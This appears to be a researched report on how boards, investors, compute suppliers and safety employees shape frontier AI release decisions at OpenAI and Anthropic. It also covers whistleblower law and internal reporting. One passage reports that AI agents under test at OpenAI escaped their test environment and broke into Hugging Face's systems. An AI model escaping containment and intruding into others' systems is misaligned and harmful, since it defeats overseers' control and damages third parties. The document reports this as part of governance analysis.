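| D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner | Enough votes to keep Altman out | Their seats, and the nonprofit's control over the research if the staff left |
| Sutskever | The fourth vote needed for the dismissal | His board seat, his shares and the company he had helped to found |
| Senior managers, including Murati, Brockman and Pachocki | Running the company, or refusing to | Their positions, their teams and any shares they held |
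| Other employees | Leaving together | Their jobs and shares, unless Microsoft replaced them |
| Microsoft | Hiring the staff | Its investment and the technology its products relied on |
| Other investors | Pressing the board to reverse its decision | The value of their stakes |

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was hoping for a return of $92 billion. It had also diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams. Nadella testified that this had created a "massive dependency" on OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Hiring OpenAI's staff was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it would be worse if they went to a competitor. His offer to hire them could therefore both help Altman and protect Microsoft.

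Fortune (2023) reported that investors, led by Microsoft, had pushed for Altman's return and for changes to the board. They couldn't vote the directors out, so they had to rely on persuasion and on the staff's threat to quit.

OpenAI's employees also had a lot of money at stake. Press reports at the time described a plan to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that plan in doubt. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate suggests the size of their holdings. Divided among 750 people, it comes to about $33 million each, though some employees would have had far more than others.

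### Why did the dismissal fail?

One explanation is that the board prepared badly. WilmerHale found that it had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. The board had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. His memo suggested people for the board to interview, but he didn't know of any effort to speak to them. He had also expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the removal.

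The directors would have taken a risk by consulting Microsoft or dozens of employees beforehand, because Altman would probably have heard about it and could have organised his supporters before the vote. But they could have prepared better by discreetly checking the memo's main claims, finding a permanent successor whom the researchers respected, and making sure that Murati would stand by the decision before they put her in charge.

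Another explanation is that the board never made its case. Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. He described the board's conduct as "amateur city" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Shear's demand for evidence suggests that even the board's own appointee was unconvinced. Employees had to decide whether to stand by a leader they knew when nobody would explain the accusation against him.

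A fuller explanation might not have been enough, though. Murati knew most of the evidence and still worked to bring Altman back, perhaps because she thought the company wouldn't survive without him. Altman could also have challenged the memo in public, because much of it was secondhand. The board probably lost support by staying silent, but it's hard to say how much.

Loyalty to Altman clearly mattered to some people. Brockman, Pachocki and other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything. It is harder to know why hundreds of others signed the letter. Some admired Altman, while others may have wanted to save their jobs or avoid being the only person on their team who hadn't signed. People also gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning, and because Altman returned, nobody found out how many of them would have left.

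The independent directors had no shares to lose, so money can't explain why they gave in, though it can explain why employees wanted the crisis to end. The danger for these directors was that the nonprofit would lose its influence over the technology it was supposed to make safe. Sutskever did own shares, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, but he testified that he hadn't been worried about losing them that weekend.

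Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. It made the threat of a mass departure more credible and gave Altman more leverage. She has a reason to emphasise outside pressure over the board's mistakes, but her account fits the order of events. The offer meant that employees who left could expect to keep their pay, their colleagues and their leader, instead of having to find new jobs separately and possibly losing their shares. Loyalty and poor communication made employees willing to oppose the board, and Microsoft's offer made it much less risky for them to do so.

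The OpenAI case fits the prediction that boards struggle to make a dismissal last when staff and suppliers oppose it. But one case can't show that such dismissals always fail, and Hewlett-Packard's dismissal of Carly Fiorina lasted.

The crisis is much weaker evidence that a board can't delay a release. Three more months of testing would have harmed OpenAI's employees and Microsoft far less than losing Altman and much of the research team, and few people would leave a job they liked over such a delay. A chief executive who accepted the board's decision could also help persuade employees to stay. The board would be in a much weaker position if the chief executive refused to comply, because the directors would then have to give way or attempt another dismissal.

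## How do investors and suppliers of computing power affect the decision?

Microsoft helped to reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, although it had no vote on OpenAI's board. Investors and suppliers have far more money at stake now. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to pay about $900 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue. Investors and suppliers seldom have any right to decide on a release, but they can make a delay more expensive and be harder to persuade the next time the developer needs funds or chips.

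### Investors with money but few votes

Large investors in a private company often bargain for a seat on the board. They may also ask for consent rights, which require the company to get their agreement before it takes certain steps, such as selling itself or borrowing heavily. A consent right affects a release decision less directly than a director's vote does. For example, an investor could refuse to approve a loan that the company needed to get through a long delay.

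Amazon and Google could not vote out Anthropic's chief executive for postponing a model, and Microsoft could not vote out OpenAI's. Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer, according to Mint's *Explained*. Its shares have no votes, and its stake can't exceed 12 per cent. Google's Anthropic shares have no votes either, as thezvi noted. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI but doesn't choose any of its directors.

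Contracts can give investors rights that their shares do not. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, lists "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over the developers in its summary of the partnerships' terms. Consultation may require only a conversation, and control could cover anything from the choice of chips to a sale of the company. These rights could include a say over releases, but the phrase isn't evidence that they do.

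### Funding in instalments

An investor who pays in stages can attach conditions to each payment. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't complete its restructuring by the end of that year. OpenAI met the deadline.

SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, not any model. It may have helped safety oversight by accident, because OpenAI had $20 billion at risk and so had good reason to accept the attorneys general's terms without a long fight. Those terms protected the committee that can halt a release.

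Some of Anthropic's funding is conditional too. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Postponing a launch shouldn't affect those milestones, since they depend on chips and data centres. Google has committed another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If the targets measure sales, a new model would make them easier to meet.

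Anthropic's agreement with the chipmaker Broadcom is more clearly tied to revenue. Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the interest rate is normally 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent, and Broadcom may convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price.

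If Anthropic had borrowed $10 billion this way, missing the conditions would add $400 million a year in interest, and Broadcom could exchange the notes for shares worth about $11.8 billion. Delaying a model could cause Anthropic to miss the conditions, but only if revenue was already close to the threshold.

OpenAI needs outside money more urgently than Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. In November OpenAI raised $11 billion, the first instalment of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. The $11 billion roughly equals one quarter's operating loss, so OpenAI will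 probably have to satisfy investors again soon.

A developer that depends on investors can evidently still cancel a release, though it should find it hard to give up a product. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns in the last days of that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

### Bills that arrive whether or not a model ships

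Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ because they count different things. In September 2026, a draft of its prospectus, the document for investors in its share sale, listed spending of at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80 per cent of this was spending that Anthropic couldn't cancel or would owe regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A later estimate of $807 billion combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

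In a filing of November 10, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045 (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)).

The table shows the largest agreements. Most of the sums are from the October filing. The Broadcom sum and most of the cancellation terms are from the September draft, when the Microsoft and SpaceX deals were smaller.

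| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to pay | Ways out for Anthropic | The supplier's other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | None for low use: it must pay any shortfall | Shareholder, reseller, competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon; otherwise it must pay any shortfall | Shareholder, reseller, competitor |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | A serious breach that Microsoft fails to put right | Investor, reseller, competitor |
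| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Default only | Lender, guarantor of some leases |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Mostly 90 days' notice | Competitor, through xAI |

A hypothetical developer owes $60 billion a year under such computing contracts and expects a new model to add $24 billion a year in revenue. If it postpones the launch by two months, it defers $4 billion of revenue but must still pay $10 billion for computing over that period.

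The delay costs the developer at most $4 billion, assuming that customers don't leave for good, and less if they later buy some of what they would have bought during those two months. The $10 billion isn't part of the delay's cost, because the developer owes it even if it launches on time.

If the developer paid only for the computing it used, the delay might save it $1 billion on chips and reduce the net cost to $3 billion. A contract with a minimum payment removes that saving.

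The developer could also run out of cash. Suppose computing is its only expense, at $10 billion over the two months, and its older products bring in $7 billion. The new model would bring in another $4 billion, enough to cover the bill. Without it, the developer would be $3 billion short after two months and $9 billion short after six. A developer with $100 billion in the bank could cover that shortfall, but one with $2 billion would have to borrow or sell shares, and the lenders or investors could make the launch a condition of the funding.

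The hypothetical bill of $60 billion a year is realistic. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year, according to Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter*. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to only $40 billion a year.

Anthropic is in a stronger position and could afford a two-month delay. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, and it raised tens of billions more by selling shares in November. The September sum alone would cover about two years of computing payments at the coming year's rate, even if Anthropic earned nothing.

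Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, will have less room to delay a model if revenue doesn't keep up with the company's computing bills, even if no one threatens him. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Amodei said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company that buys computing power far ahead could go bankrupt if it misjudges growth by a year.

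A developer that postpones a model can still use the chips meant for it, though. Anthropic told investors that it shares its computing power among all its work and that customers want more than it can supply, so it could use the spare capacity to serve older models or test the new one. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026. The rest went mainly to training, research and internal use, which a later public launch would hardly affect.

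Rosenbacke and colleagues are more pessimistic about these contracts, arguing that AI companies can't slow down because the capital behind Anthropic "bets on speed". That is too strong a claim about a company with plenty of cash that delays a release by a few weeks or months. It is more convincing for a developer that stops improving its models for a year or two, because customers would have time to leave while its bills kept growing.

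### Suppliers with conflicting interests

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, sell its models to their own cloud customers and build competing models. Amazon has invested either $13 billion or about $18 billion in Anthropic, depending on the source, and Google has invested about $23 billion. In its filing, Anthropic called the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warned that relying on them could create conflicts of interest.

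It is hard to predict whether a supplier like Amazon would want a launch delayed, because its interests conflict. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and gets its minimum payment whether or not Anthropic launches a model. It also resells Anthropic's models, so it loses fees for every week that customers have to wait. As a shareholder, it loses if the delay reduces Anthropic's value, but could lose much more if a faulty model caused a disaster. As a competitor, it might gain some customers from the delay. A minimum-payment contract puts pressure on the developer's finances while giving the supplier less reason to press for a launch.

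The three companies have become more important as resellers. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. If Anthropic's newest model was late, the cloud company could presumably promote its own models instead. It might also decline to carry a model it thought unsafe. That would keep the model from many business customers, although Anthropic could still sell to them directly.

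Suppliers can also affect how much computing power a developer has. Anthropic warned investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access. SpaceX is freer than most suppliers to cut off access. It owns xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and expected to receive about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once it had delivered all the capacity, planned for December 2026. Either side could cancel an earlier agreement worth $1.25 billion a month (capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). If the larger deal has the same terms, SpaceX could withdraw much of Anthropic's capacity at short notice, and Anthropic could cancel to cut its costs during a long delay.

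Anthropic's suppliers also depend on it. Amazon built a data centre campus, Rainier, to train and run Anthropic's models, and would need another use for the site if Anthropic failed. Broadcom has guaranteed part of a $63 billion deal in which a new company borrows money, buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom must pay the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For instance, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion.

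Broadcom's total liability could reach about $43 billion. The chips are Google's own design, and Andrew Giudici, an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, thinks they would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, according to UA.News. Broadcom would therefore have good reason to tolerate a short delay if punishing Anthropic might cause it to default.

Anthropic is trying to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. It spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners supply the land and electricity and run the data centres day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts the payments under one five-year lease at $125.2 billion before interest, or about $25 billion a year. The plan makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google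 and Microsoft, but it adds a large bill that Anthropic must pay even while a release is delayed.

### Does any supplier have a say over releases?

News accounts of Anthropic's filings describe minimum payments, cancellation terms, interest rates and voting rights. They mention no clause that lets a supplier approve, demand or block a model's release. Suppliers may have such a right in an unpublished contract, but the known terms affect releases only through money and access to chips.

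The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI, came closest to giving a supplier a say in releases. According to Microsoft's paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the two companies set up the process in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release. For each review, staff documented the model's risks and the measures taken against them, including the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

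Microsoft's paper describes a procedure, not a contract, and does not cover what would happen if Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed. Microsoft also did its own safety review before putting a model into one of its products, which gave it clear control over its own launches. It could keep a model out of Bing even after OpenAI had released it elsewhere.

Microsoft was not always the more cautious partner under shared review, as its early test of GPT-4 in India showed. Rosie Campbell testified that this model posed no great risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. When a developer gives a partner early access, a decision to delay release holds only if everyone who can already run the model also waits.

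None of these contracts, filings or statements shows an investor or supplier demanding that a developer release or hold back a particular model. Such pressure could easily be missing from public records, because an investor can ask about a launch date by phone and a chief executive can guess what the investor wants to hear. The evidence shows that backers have the means and often a motive to influence releases, but not how often they have done so.

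### Share prices after a listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but the share price still affects the company. To raise $20 billion, a developer has to sell new shares equal to about 2 per cent of its value at a valuation of $1 trillion, and 4 per cent at $500 billion. A falling price also makes shares less attractive as pay for researchers, and gives a lender such as Broadcom a larger stake when it converts its notes into shares.

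Anthropic has encouraged investors to expect frequent launches. It told them that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Usage-based sales brought in 79 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay this way can reduce their spending without waiting for a subscription to end, so a missed launch could lower revenue in the next quarter.

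Investors don't always reward speed. Meta's shares fell by 11 per cent in autumn 2025 after Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would spend up to $72 billion on AI that year, while Anthropic's rose by about 7 per cent after it postponed its next model in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading can't show how investors would react to a series of delays, or to a delay that let a competitor take a large market.

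### When backers prefer caution

The backer with a $1 billion stake in the earlier example had little financial reason to care about harm to outsiders unless it led to losses, for example through lawsuits. Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Backers have a stronger reason for caution if people can sue them as well as the developer.

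In a December 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft and Altman, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that Microsoft reviewed and approved GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model involved in the case, before its release (Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025)). The estate also alleges that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut safety testing short (Fortune, 2025). Adams's son killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which the estate blames for encouraging his delusions. These allegations have not been proven in court.

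If a court held Microsoft responsible for harm caused by an OpenAI model, Microsoft could lose more than the value of its shares in OpenAI. It might then insist on more testing before approving a model. Or it might stop reviewing OpenAI's models, because a company that never approved a launch is harder to blame for it. Making backers liable for harm would encourage caution more reliably if they couldn't escape liability by declining to review the models.

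Business customers can add to this pressure. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in 2026, so losing even one over a faulty model would hurt the company. Lucas Wyland Walter, co-founder of the tax software company CoinLedger, told Observer that unsafe or unreliable results could be very costly for companies that use AI in important decisions. He also thought Anthropic had to avoid falling too far behind its competitors.

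Customers mostly protect themselves. They would object to a model that leaked their email, like the one in the invented case. They have much less reason to object to a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, if it works well for them. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward safe and trustworthy systems, but also that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain. The market may well reward developers for protecting customers but reward them little for protecting against rarer and larger disasters.

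Some backers have publicly called for caution. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this "a warning shot" and urged developers to coordinate to keep control of the technology (Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'*).

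Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, is a supplier to OpenAI, one of its largest shareholders and a competitor. The appeal covered the whole industry and did not ask OpenAI to withhold a particular model. That fits Microsoft's financial interests, since a delay by OpenAI alone could send customers to Google or Anthropic. A slower pace for everyone would reduce the danger without OpenAI losing its place in the market.

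## What can safety staff and other employees do?

The employees who test a model know whether it is safe, which the developer's investors and suppliers seldom do, and the chief executive usually depends on their reports. Few employees can stop a release on their own authority, though Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse approval. Other employees can warn their managers, report to a regulator, resign or speak publicly.

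### Finding the fault

Safety testers have the advantage of Aghion and Tirole's well-informed subordinate, but only if they have time to find the faults.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of a thousand, and testers can run a hundred sessions a day. They have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once in thirty days, but only a 39 per cent chance in five days. If customers then run a million sessions a day, the fault will occur about a thousand times a day.

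In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that a spokesperson suggested this was unfair and called the company's practices "really rigorous". In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly", according to a memo seen by WIRED. Faster testing can make up for some of the lost time. In the example, testers running 10,000 automated sessions a day would almost certainly find the fault on the first day, provided the tests could detect it.

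Employees also need to know what their company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", so the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with staff partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much.

### What it costs to object

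Many employees own shares in their company or expect to receive them. Guggenheim (2026) writes in *AI & Tech Brief* that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic include many future billionaires and people with tens of millions of dollars.

A tester might own $5 million in shares and be due another $5 million only if they stay at the company. A delay that lowers the share price by 3 per cent would cost the tester $300,000. Losing the job for demanding the delay would cost $5 million, so the tester has much more to fear from an angry manager than from the delay. An employee who has already sold a lot of shares can better afford to quit. OpenAI completed a share buyback worth nearly $7 billion in 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The buyback may have put some of its staff in that position.

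A company can also move a troublesome employee to other work. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in 2025, less than a year after Mądry's reassignment, and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. There is no public evidence that OpenAI moved either man for opposing a release.

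Until 2024, OpenAI also used its former employees' shares to keep them quiet. In May of that year, the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

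Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within about a week of the report, the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, fear of losing their shares could have kept people quiet.

A second dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before giving information to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy in October 2024.

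Ordinary confidentiality rules still limit what employees can say. An employee may be allowed to call a model dangerous but not to publish the test results that would convince outsiders. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, gave restrictions on publishing as one reason for resigning in October 2024.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report certain dangers. Its strongest protections are for "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent them from doing so.

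An employee who reports a danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it exists but doesn't have to prove it. If the employee sues after losing their job, they must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

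Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director the report accuses. A problem can therefore reach the board without the chief executive's agreement. But if a launch is a week away, the directors may not see the report until the model has been public for months.

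California protects all employees who report violations of the law to the authorities, and SB 53 expands what counts as a violation. A large developer must now follow the safety framework it publishes under the law or face a penalty of up to $1 million. This requirement makes little difference where the framework leaves the release decision to the chief executive. For example, releasing a model against the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would probably break no rule.

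SB 53 would give little help to the tester in the invented case, who found that a model could leak private email. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To be protected, the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch broke another law, such as a privacy law. SB 53 also doesn't cover telling a journalist or posting a warning online.

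LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several other weaknesses. The definition of a covered employee might include most safety staff or only a small team, and a court may have to decide which. It generally excludes contractors, who often test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although an employee who sues can also win damages. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no law.

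The attorney general's first summary of employees' reports is due in January 2027. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how often employees have used the new protections.

### Reporting inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that the company had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025. Anthropic has since published one for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct comes under policies that Anthropic had not made public, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

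The Responsible Scaling Officer receives these reports, which is awkward because the same person approves releases. Anthropic therefore lets staff choose another recipient, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect the employee from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter and must tell the board promptly if it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk.

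Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to stop anyone from disclosing that such a clause exists. This rules out the kind of secret agreement OpenAI once used. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to postpone a release while it investigates a complaint, so a model could be released before a valid complaint is resolved, even if the employee who raised it suffers no retaliation.

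### Separate safety teams and embedded safety staff

Safety staff also depend on the people they report to. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving after a reorganisation. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain is interim head of safety systems under her. The reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

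The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it called its head of safety. As Constantin pointed out, the newspaper and OpenAI agree that the company had given these subjects to senior staff in different teams. The dispute is about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

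The change may also be smaller than "disbanded" suggests. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that OpenAI had already spread its preparedness work across several teams. In the original article, Constantin complained that no single team had the whole picture. Jain may have that picture, since the subject leaders all report to her, but her boss is responsible for research as well as safety.

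Critics made a similar complaint in 2024, after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned. The team studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI moved the team's remaining researchers into its wider research division, saying this was better than keeping them isolated. Holmes, writing in The Information, thought the critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

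| | Separate safety team | Safety staff inside research or product teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda | The head of safety | A manager who may also be responsible for the launch |
| When they see the model | Possibly late, once others have built it | Throughout its development |
| Who can escalate a concern | The head of safety, often directly to the chief executive | Their manager, unless they have another route |
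| Who can outvote them | Other executives | Their own colleagues, before any executive hears of the problem |

Suppose all twelve of a company's safety specialists think a model is too dangerous to release. If they work in one team, the chief executive receives a unanimous objection. If the company instead divides them evenly among six product teams of twenty, each team has two specialists and eighteen colleagues who may want to meet the launch date. The chief executive could then receive six recommendations to release the model and never learn that every safety specialist objected.

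Safety specialists who work with the people building a model might fix a fault months earlier than a separate team, which might discover it only after the company has announced a launch date. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders, but Fortune reported that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

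A company can get some of the benefits of both embedded and independent safety staff by placing specialists in product teams but having them report to a head of safety outside those teams. This helps only if the head of safety can take a disagreement to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could provide such a route.

### Leaving or staying to criticise

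Several of OpenAI's safety leaders resigned in 2024. Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, joined Anthropic, though Schulman later left. Andrea Vallone, who had led research on how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress, had also joined Anthropic by early 2026, according to TechBriefly (2026). These moves may have made Anthropic safer, but OpenAI lost some of the employees most likely to criticize it.

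Employees who leave an AI developer aren't necessarily protesting. OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist all left in the summer of 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026), but so did executives who didn't work on safety.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because, he wrote, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He accused both of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

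Giving up the shares made his warning more credible, because he no longer profited from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. But he was warning about the direction of the whole industry. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to ensure that AI far more capable than people would be safe. He also thought the company was "trying its best", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. *Anthropic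 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to keep building.

By staying at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks kept their access to its models and their influence over its research. Coxon could speak more freely after leaving, but lost both. Anthropic's safety researchers may find it hard to make the credible threat to leave that Hirschman described. If they think every rival would be more reckless, they will be reluctant to weaken Anthropic by resigning, and its leaders probably know that.

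### The 2026 letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the possibility that AI would soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of that work. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and by September the statement had more than 1,300.

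The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately or withhold a model. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. This is less surprising given that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Meta declined to comment, although its AI chief scientist had signed (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

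The 2026 letter on pacing was easier for the companies to support than one that made demands of them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together unless the board reinstated Altman. In another letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were negotiating an arrangement with the military that Anthropic had rejected. The pacing letter contained no threat to leave, so it doesn't show what would happen if researchers who are hard to replace refused to work on a release.

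The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

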